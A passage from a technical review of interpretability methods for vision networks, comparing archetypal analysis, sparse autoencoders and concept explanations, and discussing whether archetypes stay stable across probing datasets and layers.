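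Brzozowski and Chung also suspect that uncentred cosines inflated the original scores. *Archetypal SAE* describes a standardisation step that would remove the shared mean, but they found no such step in the public code. The published stable ranks limit how much this could matter. A dictionary's stable rank is low when its atoms share a dominant direction, and it is 5.9 for the relaxed variant. If the atoms have length one, as the paper's definitions assume, then atoms paired at random from two such dictionaries have an average cosine of at most 1/5.9 = 0.17. The best pairing of 2,000 atoms would score higher than a random one, but the shared start looks like the more serious problem, even if it is useful for recreating a particular dictionary.

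### From repeated runs to changed datasets

All the stability figures for DINOv2 come from runs that differed only in random seed. *Archetypal SAE* reports a similar trend when the dataset changed by 5% or 10%, but gives no numbers. If this means replacing that share of the images, the two datasets would still have at least 90% in common, which is a milder change than drawing a fresh sample from the same source.

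A larger change to the probing dataset would raise a problem that repeated runs avoid, because the 32,000 centres come from that dataset. If researchers recompute the centres for the new images, the runs no longer start from the same dictionary, and the score of 0.927 may not hold. If they keep the old centres, the atoms must stay in or near the hull of the first dataset, so they would agree partly by construction and might describe the new images poorly. A fair test would report the matching score and the transfer fit for both versions.

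The high scores for Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF also come from repeated runs on the same images. They suggest that these methods would have a high refit baseline, but they do not measure the effect of new images.

### A network that computes with its archetypes

The methods described so far leave the network's computation unchanged. In *The Polytopal Neural Network*, Wedenborg and colleagues instead built archetypes into the network. Each constrained layer replaces the activation with a mixture of K learned archetypes and passes only this mixture to the next layer. The archetypes are the corners of a polytope, which is a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions, and later layers cannot use any information that lies outside it.

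A constrained layer in the small image classifiers works as follows:

1. The network stores a learned corpus of 2,048 points, each a weighted average of training images. The earlier layers turn these into activations, and the archetypes are mixtures of the results.
2. For each new image, a small auxiliary network estimates the coordinates, and K rounds of a more exact method refine them.
3. The layer multiplies the coordinates by the archetypes and passes on the result.
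4. During training, the classification error adjusts the archetypes together with the rest of the network.

The auxiliary network is trained only to find mixtures close to the activation. It is not updated using the classification error, so it cannot learn coordinates that help the classifier but misrepresent the activation. Training begins with an ordinary, unconstrained network. The archetypes are then trained with most of that network frozen, and finally everything is trained together.

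The larger experiments used ConvNeXt-T, a small version of ConvNeXt. The archetypes describe individual tokens in the last feature map, and the corpus consists of token vectors rather than blended images. The classifier averages the token mixtures and applies a linear formula, so each token makes an exact, additive contribution to each class score. In one picture of a snake, the tokens on the head were made up mostly of an archetype whose training examples show the scale pattern of a hognose snake. Because these models don't refine the estimated coordinates, the coordinates are exactly what the classifier uses, but they may not give the closest possible mixture.

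#### The cost in accuracy

The constraint usually reduces accuracy by a few percentage points or less, unless K is very small:

| Images | Network | K | Unconstrained | With archetypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 (100 classes) | ConvNeXt-T | 25 | 94.6% | 91.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | ConvNeXt-T | 150 | 94.6% | 92.5% |
| ImageNet-1k (1,000 classes) | ConvNeXt-T | 128 | 81.2% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet-1k | ConvNeXt-T | 256 | 81.2% | 78.9% |
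| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Small convolutional network | 3 | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 25 | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Frozen compact vision transformer | 10 | 94.47% | 94.46% |
| PathMNIST (tissue) | Small convolutional network | 25 | 90.4% | 89.1% |

Wedenborg and colleagues point out that the ConvNeXt models with 25 and 128 archetypes keep 96.9% of the unconstrained accuracy. The drop in performance looks larger when measured by errors, since the error rate on ImageNet-100 rises by about half, from 5.4% to 8.3%.

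Most of the 2.6-point drop must come from requiring mixtures or from computing them approximately, rather than from having fewer dimensions. The 128 archetypes for ImageNet-1k span at most 127 dimensions, but an unconstrained network with a 128-dimensional layer in the same place still reached 81.1%.

Another variant replaces each activation with its nearest prototype, as in k-means. On a small set of handwritten digits with K = 25, a simple network reached 86.7% with mixtures and 44.1% with nearest prototypes, compared with 93.5% without the constraint. A single prototype loses much more of the information that network uses than a mixture does.

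#### Removing the top archetype

Wedenborg and colleagues tested whether the coordinates matter to the output by removing the archetype with the largest weight for an image and rescaling the other weights to sum to one. In the small convolutional classifier, this changed more predictions than removing an archetype at random. They ran a similar test on autoencoders that reconstruct images, using 1,000 test images for each autoencoder. They did not report this kind of test for the ImageNet models.

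Removing the top archetype should usually affect the output more than removing one at random, simply because it changes more of the mixture, which is all the next layer receives. If the coordinates are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, removing the top archetype changes 70% of the mixture, while removing one at random changes 33% on average. With 25 archetypes, a random removal would change only 4% on average. The test supports the claim that the network uses its archetypes, but it does not show that they are meaningful or that another training run would find them again. A stricter test would compare removals that change the mixture by the same amount.

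#### What a change of dataset would mean here

*The Polytopal Neural Network* does not test a change of dataset. Its experiments cover many image sets, but each set has its own trained or fine-tuned network, and the paper does not compare archetypes between sets or between random seeds. Accuracy varies little across seeds for the larger networks, but two equally accurate networks can have quite different archetypes.

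The question also changes when the archetypes are part of the network. They are fixed after training, so their positions cannot depend on the probing dataset. A new dataset can still change how well the archetypes describe the images and which examples people use to name them. A researcher could measure how well they describe the images by comparing activations just before and just after the constrained layer, as with the corpus residual.

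Training on a different image set would change the archetypes, but it would normally change the earlier layers too. The axes of the two activation spaces would then no longer correspond, so a matching score between the archetypes would mean little. Comparing the coordinates of the same images would still work. A simpler option is to train two sets of archetypes on different images using the frozen transformer, which would keep the axes the same.

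The frozen-network study by Wedenborg, Dorszewski and colleagues does address changes in the images, but with archetypes fitted after training.

### The methods side by side

The fit figures below measure different things. The percentages of variance are for DINOv2, and the figure for the polytopal network is classification accuracy. The training times are for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

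| Method | Fit | Repeatability on the same data | Cost | Does the network use the prototypes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | One centre per activation, so coarse | Not in the DINOv2 comparison | Low; simple averages and distances | No |
| Archetypal analysis | Depends on K; poor for points far outside the region the archetypes span | Nearly perfect in simulations with the right K, lower with too many archetypes | Moderate; grows with data points × dimensions × K | No |
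| Semi-NMF | 67.4% of variance | 0.925 | High at this scale; many passes over the tokens | No |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% of variance | 0.933 | High at this scale; many passes over the tokens | No |
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% of variance | 0.542 | High; 50 passes over ImageNet | No |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% of variance | 0.927, with identical starting dictionaries | High; k-means first, then 50 passes | No |
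| SimplEx | Depends on the corpus; the residual shows the error for each image | Identical prototypes for the same corpus | No training; one small optimisation per image | No |
| Polytopal network | 78.6% accuracy on ImageNet-1k, against 81.2% unconstrained | Not measured | 2.8 times the normal training time with K = 10, 4.7 times with K = 25 | Yes |

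## What experiments with changed image sets have found

Wedenborg and colleagues make the most direct claim that archetypes survive a change of images, in *Explaining Latent Representations of Neural Networks with Archetypal Analysis*. Other experiments also changed the images, but they measured the names people give to parts of a network, how useful a layer is for classification, or how similar two networks are. Some of their results appear to conflict with the claim, mostly because the experiments measured different things.

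### The claim that archetypes do not depend on the dataset

Wedenborg and colleagues fitted archetypes to each layer of trained convolutional networks and vision transformers "across multiple classification tasks". They conclude that the archetypes are robust, independent of the dataset, and show how each layer's representation differs from the others. The abstract gives no stability scores and does not rank the layers by stability. It also does not name the specific networks, layers or image sets, the number of archetypes, or the measure of agreement.

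These details affect how strong the claim is. If "robust" refers to reconstruction, the archetypes could rotate by 60 degrees, as in the hexagon example, and still count as robust. If it refers to the archetypes' positions, the score is hard to interpret without a refit baseline and a chance level.

"Dataset-independent" could mean several things. The relevant meaning here is that one frozen network gives the same archetypes when researchers probe it with different images. The phrase could instead mean that networks trained on different tasks all have similar kinds of archetypes. But each network has its own activation space, so this would not show that any archetype stays in place when the probing images change. A weaker meaning is that the method needs no hand-picked examples. The abstract stresses that the explanations, unlike those of SimplEx, do not rely on "user-defined corpora", but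 archetypes fitted automatically still depend on the images supplied.

In *The Polytopal Neural Network*, Wedenborg and colleagues later cite the study as confirming that "stable archetypes exist within pretrained networks". Four people (Wedenborg, Dorszewski, Wickstrøm and Mørup) worked on both papers, so the citation is not independent support. The later wording is also weaker, since archetypes can be stable between random starts but not between datasets.

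The convex-hull argument makes the claim plausible for a new sample of similar photographs, but less plausible for an image set that lacks some of the original set's extremes.

### Explaining one network with two sets of photographs

The best-known result on the other side is from Ramaswamy and colleagues, who explained the same network with two different probing datasets. The network was a ResNet18 trained on photographs from Places365 to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The probing datasets were ADE20k, which has 19,733 images, and Pascal, which has about half as many. The researchers used 60% of each dataset to build the explanations, 20% to tune them and 20% to report results.

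The explanations differed between the datasets under all three methods tested. The methods work quite differently, though, and only one fits anything in activation space.

#### A simple baseline

The baseline method predicts the network's output from the concept labels that people gave each image. It fits a logistic regression with a penalty that favours using few concepts, then explains each scene class by the concepts with the largest weights.

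| Scene | Top concepts from ADE20k | Top concepts from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Corn field | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Legislative chamber | Seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | Mic, book, paper |

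The method finds correlations within the probing images, so it can explain a corn field by the presence of a dog, even though a person would not. Dogs are 24 times as common in Pascal as in ADE20k. Images of the same scene class also differ between the two datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

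This method uses only the network's predictions and the human labels, so we cannot tell from its results whether anything in the hidden layers' activation space moved.

#### Naming neurons

NetDissect, the second method, names individual neurons. A neuron here means one channel of a convolutional layer's feature map, which has a value at each position. The method marks the image regions where that value is unusually high and compares them with the regions that people labelled with each concept. Each concept's score is the area where the two sets of regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. If a neuron is highly active on 100 pixels, horses cover 120 pixels, and 32 pixels are in both, the score for "horse" is 32 / 188 = 0.17. The neuron is named after the concept with the highest score.

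Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the names from ADE20k and Pascal for 123 neurons in the penultimate layer that scored highly enough under both datasets. Counting pairs such as "plant" and "potted plant" as similar, they report very different names for 60 neurons (49%) in the main text and 69 (56%) in the appendix. Neuron 239 is a clear mismatch, named "pool table" from ADE20k (a score of 0.069) and "horse" from Pascal (0.171).

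These scores are low, which helps explain why the names change so easily. In the example above, the score is 0.17, and 68 of the 100 highly active pixels are outside any horse. A neuron's name is only the best match among the dataset's labels, and a different dataset has different labels. Seven neurons get the name "pool table" with ADE20k, but with Pascal the same seven are named "airplane", "ceiling", "horse", "food", "bird", "motorbike" and "TV monitor". Eleven neurons get the name "bus" with Pascal. Only two of them have that name with ADE20k, and the names of the other nine include "bookcase", "tent" and "washing machine".

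Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether each renamed neuron detects two things, with each dataset revealing only one of them. Only 7 of the 69 renamed neurons scored above 0.04, the usual threshold, for both names, so most of the changes don't seem to come from neurons with two clear meanings. The check is less informative if a dataset has few labelled examples of the other dataset's concept, because the score will then be low whatever the neuron responds to.

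About half of the neurons' names changed even though their positions were fixed, as in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

#### Directions for concepts

TCAV, the third method, does fit a model to the activations. For each concept, it trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of images that contain the concept from those of images that don't. The classifier's weight vector points in the direction in which the concept becomes more likely.

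Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted these vectors in the penultimate layer for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both datasets. The cosine between the two vectors for the same concept averaged 0.078 according to the main text, or 0.087 according to the results table. Among five concepts they selected at random, the cosines ranged from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling". Random directions in a 512-dimensional space have cosines that average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.044, so the two vectors for "rock" are no more similar than random directions would be.

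Averaged over the concepts, the classifiers scored a random image with the concept above a random image without it 92.0% of the time on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal. A small example shows how two good classifiers for "rock" can point in unrelated directions.

Suppose that activations in each of two channels are, on average, two units higher for images with dogs than for images without. In the first dataset, the standard deviation within each group is 1 in channel 1 and 3 in channel 2. If the channels vary independently and follow normal distributions, the best linear classifier weights each channel by its difference in means divided by its variance, so the weights are in the ratio 9 to 1. In the second dataset, the standard deviations are swapped, so the ratio is 1 to 9.

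Dogs have exactly the same effect on the activations in both datasets, but the cosine between the two concept vectors is only 0.22. Each classifier ranks 93% of pairs correctly on its own dataset and 70% on the other. So a concept vector depends on everything else in the probing images as well as on the concept. Archetypes also depend on the whole dataset, but they follow the extremes of the data rather than the boundary between two labelled groups, so we can't infer from a low cosine between concept vectors how far the archetypes would move.

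The experiment also lacks a baseline for refitting on the same dataset, because Ramaswamy and colleagues compare ADE20k with Pascal but not one half of ADE20k with the other. With 512 weights to fit and few images of some concepts, classifiers trained on the two halves might also point in rather different directions. If their average cosine were 0.9, the change of dataset would explain nearly all of the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal, but if it were 0.2, most of that disagreement would exist without any change of dataset. The same applies to the neuron names, some of which would probably change between two samples of the same photographs.

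#### Copying the last layer

Ramaswamy and colleagues report a test in their appendix that uses no concept labels. They removed the network's final linear layer and trained a new one to reproduce the original predictions, using only the probing images. The original layer's weights would reproduce every prediction, but the new layer matched the original prediction for only 63.7% of images with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k.

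The researchers interpret these figures as an upper limit on how much of the model the probing images can explain. Part of the shortfall may come from having too few images. Pascal has on average fewer than 28 images for each of the 365 scene classes, and they are surely not spread evenly. When the researchers repeated the test on a network that classifies bird species, using images similar to its training data, the figure was 89.3%.

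This result bears more directly on archetypes than the neuron names do. It suggests that the Pascal images do not reveal some of the distinctions the network makes between scenes. If their activations miss whole regions of activation space, archetypes fitted to them cannot reach those regions either.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concept explanations are valid only for images like those used to produce them, but acknowledge that they tested each method in only one setting. The evidence on changing the dataset comes from one convolutional network and one pair of datasets, and the two methods that use the network's internal activations take them only from its penultimate layer.

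### Which layers stay useful on unfamiliar images

A third group of experiments measures how well a layer's activations support a new classification task. In linear probing, researchers freeze the network, record one layer's activations for a set of labelled images, and train a linear classifier on them. If the classifier performs well on held-out images, the classes are largely linearly separable at that layer.

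In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat and colleagues probed a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. They used 11 image sets, including flowers, pets, sketches and photographs with added noise or blur. On images similar to the training data, accuracy rose towards the last layers. As the images became less similar, accuracy fell more in the last layers than in the intermediate ones.

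When the network was then fine-tuned on each image set (trained further on those images) and probed again, the best layers were now at the end. This control shows that the last layers do badly when the network's training has not prepared them for the images, rather than in general.

The study ranks the image sets by the accuracy of the fine-tuned network. It assumes that lower accuracy means a larger shift, and does not measure how unfamiliar each set is. But noisy photographs may be hard to classify even when they are familiar, so the ranking partly reflects difficulty.

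The result also helps resolve an older disagreement. Skean and colleagues reported in 2025 that the last layer was best in most vision transformers, and that only models trained to predict images piece by piece benefited from intermediate layers. Odonnat and colleagues point out that those vision experiments used only ImageNet, which was part of the models' pretraining data.

#### A larger study

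*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 15 vision models and 18 image sets, using nearly 90,000 trained classifiers. The models range from 22 million to 7 billion parameters and include ordinary vision transformers, DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and AIMv2, which is trained to predict parts of its input.

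In the larger study, the best place to probe was most often in the final block, at the feedforward activation just after the operation that widens each token, rather than at the block's output. This complicates the conclusion that the last layers fail. Across all depths, feedforward activations were best for 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and image set, while block outputs were best for 5.9%.

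The smaller study had found that the same feedforward activation was useful in intermediate layers but became much worse near the end when the shift was large. The results may differ partly because the first study used the class token to represent each image as one vector, while the second averaged the patch tokens. The studies also used different models, so comparing them does not isolate the cause. A statement about "the last layer" needs to specify at least where in the block the researcher recorded and which tokens they used.

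Across the studies, the choice of probing location matters more on harder image sets. Odonnat and colleagues define a set's difficulty as the average error when probing the final block output, the usual location. They found a correlation of 0.87 between this difficulty and the gain from probing the best location instead. Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because a classifier with 99% accuracy can gain at most one percentage point. The next table therefore also gives the gain as a share of the errors, for the ordinary vision transformer with 307 million parameters.

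| Image set | Accuracy at the final block output | Gain at the best place | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 89.9% | 5.4 points | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 1.2 points | 24% |
| Sketches | 45.1% | 7.3 points | 13% |
| Quickdraw (simple drawings) | 43.5% | 4.1 points | 7% |

Measured by the share of errors removed, the gain shrinks from the flowers to the drawings. DINOv2 is an exception, as the best place removes 11% of its errors on sketches and 21% on Quickdraw. The gains in accuracy points are real, but they are weaker evidence for an effect of unfamiliar images than the correlation of 0.87 suggests. They are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best place using the test results.

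The study's most convincing evidence comes from corrupted photographs. Odonnat and colleagues trained classifiers on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions with changed contrast, noise, blur or snow, at three levels of severity. Only the quality of the images changed, not their classes. As the corruption became more severe, the best depth moved towards earlier layers and its advantage over the final block output grew. They say their results are consistent with Head2Toe, a 2022 method by Evci and colleagues that combines features from many layers and gains most on images far from the pretraining data.

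#### Usefulness and position

A layer can become less useful for classification while its archetypes barely move. Suppose a layer's activations fill a triangle ten units across, and two bird species differ only in one additional channel, where one has the value −0.1 and the other 0.1. A linear classifier separates them perfectly. If blurring the photographs moves both species to zero in that channel and changes nothing else, the classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to chance level, 50%, but the three archetypes move by about 0.1 at most.

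This is likely to matter in practice, because the two methods weight small differences differently. Archetypal analysis minimises squared distances, so directions with little variation hardly affect it. In the larger study, Odonnat and colleagues rescaled each channel before training the classifiers, so a small but reliable difference counts as much as a large one.

Archetypes can also change while a classifier stays accurate. If a new image set has no horses, for example, an archetype near the horse activations may disappear, while a classifier for cats and dogs works as well as before. The probing results therefore neither support nor contradict the claim that archetypes are stable. But they give a reason to test late layers on unfamiliar images, for which training has prepared the network least.

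### Similarity between networks

Two networks that represent one image set in similar ways may not do so on another. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, raise this as a problem for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models converge on a shared representation as they improve. The evidence for convergence usually comes from individual datasets. As the title indicates, they find that how consistent the similarity is across datasets depends on what the networks were trained to do.

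Consistency in the sense of Ciernik and colleagues concerns the similarity between networks, which can stay constant while the archetypes in each network change. For example, two identical copies of a network are perfectly similar on every image set, however much their archetypes change between photographs and sketches, because the archetypes change in the same way in both. Even perfect consistency would therefore not show that archetypes are stable.

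A change in the similarity between two networks also doesn't show that their archetypes have changed. Two networks might represent animals similarly and vehicles differently, so their similarity would change with the proportion of animals in the image set. But each network could keep the same archetypes throughout, as long as the set always included both kinds of image and there were enough archetypes to cover them.

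### Which findings can all be true

The table sets out what each experiment compared, and whether a change in its result would mean that archetypes had moved.

| Evidence | What it compares across image sets | Would a change mean that archetypes had moved? |
|---|---|---|
| Wedenborg and colleagues, on frozen networks | Archetypes, by a measure the abstract does not name | Yes, if the measure is position and the network is the same |
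| Ramaswamy and colleagues, baseline | Concepts that predict the output | No; it does not use hidden layers |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, NetDissect | Names of fixed axes | No; the axes cannot move |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, TCAV | Directions of linear classifiers | Not necessarily; they also depend on the background images |
| Odonnat and colleagues, both studies | Accuracy of linear classifiers | No; small differences can matter a lot to a classifier |
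| Ciernik and colleagues | Similarity of two networks | No; both networks can change together |

Archetypes can be stable even when neuron names are not, because position and meaning are separate properties. Anyone who relies on Wedenborg and colleagues to justify names for archetypes would also need evidence that the names are stable.

Archetypes can also stay stable while late layers become less useful, as the bird example shows. Unstable names fit well with the probing results, because Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the penultimate layer, and unfamiliar images cause the most trouble in late layers of the transformers that Odonnat and colleagues studied. Names might be more stable in earlier layers, but the experiment with ADE20k and Pascal did not include any of those layers.

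The concept vectors come closest to a real conflict, because they are fitted to the activations of a hidden layer, as archetypes are, and they changed almost completely. Both results can be true, since a classifier's direction can change even when the concept has not. But the spread of the activations in different directions also affects archetypes when there are too few of them to cover the data. If that spread differs enough between ADE20k and Pascal to turn the concept vectors almost at random, it would be surprising if ten archetypes stayed exactly where they were.

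The findings are compatible, but some could still be wrong. None of the other experiments measured the positions of archetypes, so they don't test Wedenborg and colleagues' claim.

### An experiment that could expose a contradiction

The simplest way to test whether the results conflict is to fit archetypes in the setting where the explanations changed. This means using the same ResNet18 trained on Places365, the same penultimate layer and the same two probing datasets:

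1. Draw two separate samples of 5,000 images from each dataset.
2. Average each image's activations over positions.
3. Fit archetypes to each sample from many random starts, with the same K throughout.
4. On the same samples, fit the concept vectors and name the neurons, using only concepts that people labelled in both datasets.
5. For all three methods, compare the agreement within each dataset to the agreement between datasets.

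Step 4 removes differences that come only from the vocabulary, such as "pool table" for a dataset with no pool-table labels. Step 5 adds the refit baselines missing from the original experiment.

If the archetypes agree about as well between the datasets as within them, while the names and concept vectors change, then both groups are right about what they measured. If the archetypes are repeatable within each dataset but differ between the two, then "dataset-independent" is false for this layer and this change of images. That would contradict Wedenborg and colleagues, provided they meant the claim to cover one frozen network probed with different photographs. If the concept vectors agree as poorly within ADE20k as they do between the datasets, then the low cosine similarities that Ramaswamy and colleagues reported would come mostly from fitting classifiers to limited data.

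The archetypes will probably move somewhat if K is small, because the datasets differ greatly in how often some subjects appear. Repeating the test after matching the share of images with dogs and other common objects would show whether frequency is the cause. If the archetypes still moved, the cause would more likely be how people framed and selected the photographs, or extremes that occur in only one dataset.

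The same samples can also test whether people give an archetype the same name when the dataset changes. The researcher would take one archetype fitted to ADE20k and find the images nearest to it in each dataset. People who do not know which dataset the images came from would then name the two groups. Because the archetype stays fixed, any difference in the names beyond the usual disagreement between people would come from the images available in each dataset.

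Corrupted photographs are better than a second dataset for separating changes in archetype position from changes in usefulness, because each corrupted CIFAR-10 image has an original that shows the same object. The class balance and subject matter are therefore identical. A researcher could fit archetypes to the clean and corrupted versions at several depths of a vision transformer and measure probing accuracy at the same places. If accuracy fell sharply in the last block while the archetypes there stayed in place, the bird example would hold in a real network. If both changed together, the loss of usefulness might be part of a larger shift in the layer's activations. The result could differ between the block output and the feedforward activation, so the experiment should record both.

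## Reading stability layer by layer

If a network's archetypes agree well across image sets in its early layers but poorly in its late ones, the difference could come from the network, the images, or fitting the same number of archetypes at every layer. Separating these causes requires knowing how each layer's archetypes relate to the next layer's.

### Following an archetype to the next layer

An archetype is a point in one layer's activation space. Feeding that point into the next layer usually gives the wrong result, because it differs from the same mixture of the images' activations in that layer. Suppose an archetype is half image A and half image B, and their values in one channel are −2 and 2. The archetype's value is the average, 0. If the next operation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, the archetype stays at 0, but the images' values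 become 0 and 2, which average to 1.

The two routes agree if the operation is linear over the images in the mixture. For instance, values of 1 and 3 average 2 both before and after ReLU. But a layer applies such operations to hundreds of channels, so the two routes will probably disagree in at least some of them when an archetype mixes dissimilar images.

Some archetypes cannot go through the next layer properly. An average over positions no longer has the grid that a convolution needs. A single token can go through self-attention, but the result lacks what the image's other tokens would have added.

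The solution is to pass the images forward instead of the archetype:

1. Fit archetypes at both layers on the same images.
2. Use the weights in C to find the images behind each archetype at the earlier layer.
3. Record those images' activations at the later layer, and compute their coordinates there.
4. Repeat step 3 with held-out images, weighting each by its coordinate on the earlier archetype.

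Looking at the images individually before averaging is useful because their average coordinates are the same whether half of them end up entirely at one later archetype and half at another, or every image is an even blend of the two.

In *The Polytopal Neural Network*, Wedenborg and colleagues trace two tissue images through two constrained layers with ten archetypes each. Each archetype in that network is a valid input to the next layer, because the next layer receives only mixtures of archetypes. In an ordinary network, an archetype is not guaranteed to be a valid input to the next layer.

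#### A small example

Take four images, two archetypes at an early layer ("green" and "striped") and two at a later layer ("plant" and "animal"):

| Image | Green | Striped | Plant | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Frog | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Zebra | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Reeds | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |

To see what "green" corresponds to in the later layer, we average the images' coordinates there, weighting each image by how green it is. The plant share is (1.0 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 1.0) / 2.4 = 65% for "green" and 40% for "striped". The unweighted average over all four images is 55%, so "green" is only slightly more plant-like than a typical image.

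Removing the frog raises the plant share for "green" to 88%, even though no archetype has moved, so the links between layers also depend on the images. A researcher comparing the traces from two probing datasets should compute both on the same third set of images.

#### Links and causes

The table shows which archetypes occur together, but not whether one produces the other. Other methods estimate how much one layer's concepts influence another's. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) draws weighted connections between concepts it discovers at different layers, and *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) builds a similar graph from input to output.

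*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tests such links by intervention. It selects the sparse autoencoder features that seem most important for an image's predicted class, removes those at one layer, and measures how much those at later layers weaken. In a supervised vision transformer, they weakened by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% when randomly selected features were removed. Because random removal already has a large effect, a comparable test with archetypes would need the same control.

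#### Comparing layers that share axes

Each block in a vision transformer adds its output to the vector it receives, so activation vectors have the same length in every block. A researcher can therefore apply one block's prototypes directly to another block's activations. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) did this with sparse autoencoders on the class token, at different layers and stages of training. They compared how a feature ranked the same images at two layers or stages.

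They point out that a low score may mean either that the feature is gone or that it is still present in a shifted, rotated or split form that the old autoencoder cannot detect. They therefore also train a new autoencoder at each place, look for the best-matching feature, and use the higher of the two scores. The same approach would work for archetypes, but choosing the best match and then the higher score raises the agreement expected by chance.

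Järve and colleagues find that, during training, deeper layers stabilise earlier and more strongly than shallow ones. This finding does not predict how a trained network's archetypes respond to new images.

#### Extremes can disappear or appear between layers

An image that is extreme at one layer need not be extreme at the next. Stability can therefore differ between neighbouring layers because of the function that connects them. Here are two cases with a single channel and two archetypes, which are always the smallest and largest values:

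| Next layer computes | Values in set A | Values in set B | Archetypes at the earlier layer | Archetypes at the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | −2, 0, 2 | −2, −1, 1, 2 | −2 and 2 for both sets | 0 and 2 for A, 1 and 2 for B |
| ReLU | −4, −1, 3 | −1, 3 | −4 and 3 for A, −1 and 3 for B | 0 and 3 for both sets |

In the first row, the image at 0 is in the middle of set A and doesn't affect the earlier archetypes. The absolute value, which a network can compute by adding two ReLUs, makes it an extreme, so its absence from set B changes the archetypes at the next layer. In the second row, ReLU sends both −4 and −1 to zero, so a difference between the image sets at the earlier layer disappears at the next.

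### What is known about the change from layer to layer

In an influential 2021 study, Raghu and colleagues compared ResNets with vision transformers by measuring how similarly each pair of layers arranges the same images. In ResNets, the layers fell into distinct stages, with little similarity between low and high layers. The layers of vision transformers were much more alike, partly because of their skip connections. When the researchers trained transformers without skip connections in one block, the layers before that block had little similarity to those after it. Removing the skip connections from a middle block also reduced accuracy by 4%.

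Neighbouring blocks of a transformer therefore share much of their content, and twelve similar stability scores are far from twelve independent confirmations.

#### From colours to objects

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) examined what neurons respond to at each depth in a ResNet50 and four vision transformers. The transformers share a design of 12 blocks of 768 neurons but differ in training: a supervised classifier, DINOv2, CLIP (trained to match images with text) and MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of images).

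CLIP-Dissect named each neuron by finding the probing images that activated it most and using CLIP to choose the word that best fit those images. The probing dataset had 113,305 images, and the candidate labels were 20,000 common English words.

In all four transformers, colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. In the first layer of the supervised transformer, for example, 19 neurons were labelled "green". Textures and materials were mostly in early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated late ones. The number of different labels grew from fewer than 100 in early layers to about twice as many in late ones. ResNet50 showed the same general pattern, with more emphasis on textures.

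*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* supports this progression with a different method. In it, people annotated about 6,600 sparse autoencoder features from every layer of three transformers. Some early features responded to colours and lines, and one later feature responded to the foreheads of various animals. The annotators found features in the middle layers hardest to interpret, so unstable names there may reflect the difficulty of naming the features rather than any movement.

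Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the neurons whose labels scored above their layer's average. That left a similar number in every layer, roughly 310 to 330 in the transformers, so the study cannot show which layers' neurons are easiest to label. All the labels also come from one combined probing dataset, and the researchers note that the scores depend on it. The broad shift from colours to objects is probably reliable because it appears in several models and with two methods, but individual labels are less so.

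Training the networks further on a narrow task changed the labels. With blood-cell images, the share of colour and texture labels rose, and object, animal and plant labels became less common. This training also changed the networks' weights, so the result does not show what would happen to the labels if only the probing images changed.

#### Smooth and irregular changes

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, measured how much the neighbourhoods of images change between layers. For each image, they found its nearest neighbour at layer A and looked up that neighbour's rank by distance at layer B. Their measure, called information imbalance, is

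Δ(A → B) = (2 / N) × average rank at B

where N is the number of images. It is close to 0 if the nearest neighbours stay the same and about 1 if they are shuffled at random. With the 10,000 images they used, a value of 0.2 means that the nearest neighbour at A is, on average, the 1,000th nearest at B.

The measure changed smoothly with depth in the transformers but irregularly in ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier with 350 million parameters. Compared with the middle layer, the measure in ConvNeXt was about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at layer 7. Using more images did not smooth the curve.

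The difference between transformers and convolutional networks may depend partly on training. ConvNeXt networks trained with other objectives, including one without labels, changed more smoothly than the large ConvNeXt classifiers but less smoothly than the transformers. Smaller ConvNeXt classifiers had larger jumps than the large ones. All the convolutional networks were from the ConvNeXt family.

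In a network like ConvNeXt, testing one layer per stage may not show how stable the neighbouring layers are, and a sudden dip in stability at one layer could be real. An isolated dip is more surprising in a transformer, so a researcher should first check whether the archetypes at that block are repeatable.

#### What classifiers discard

Mahaut and Baroni also tested whether neighbouring images share low-level properties. They measured edge density, colour warmth and texture complexity in 2,000 images, and for each property grouped the highest 100, middle 100 and lowest 100 images. They then counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours belonged to at least one of the same nine groups as the image.

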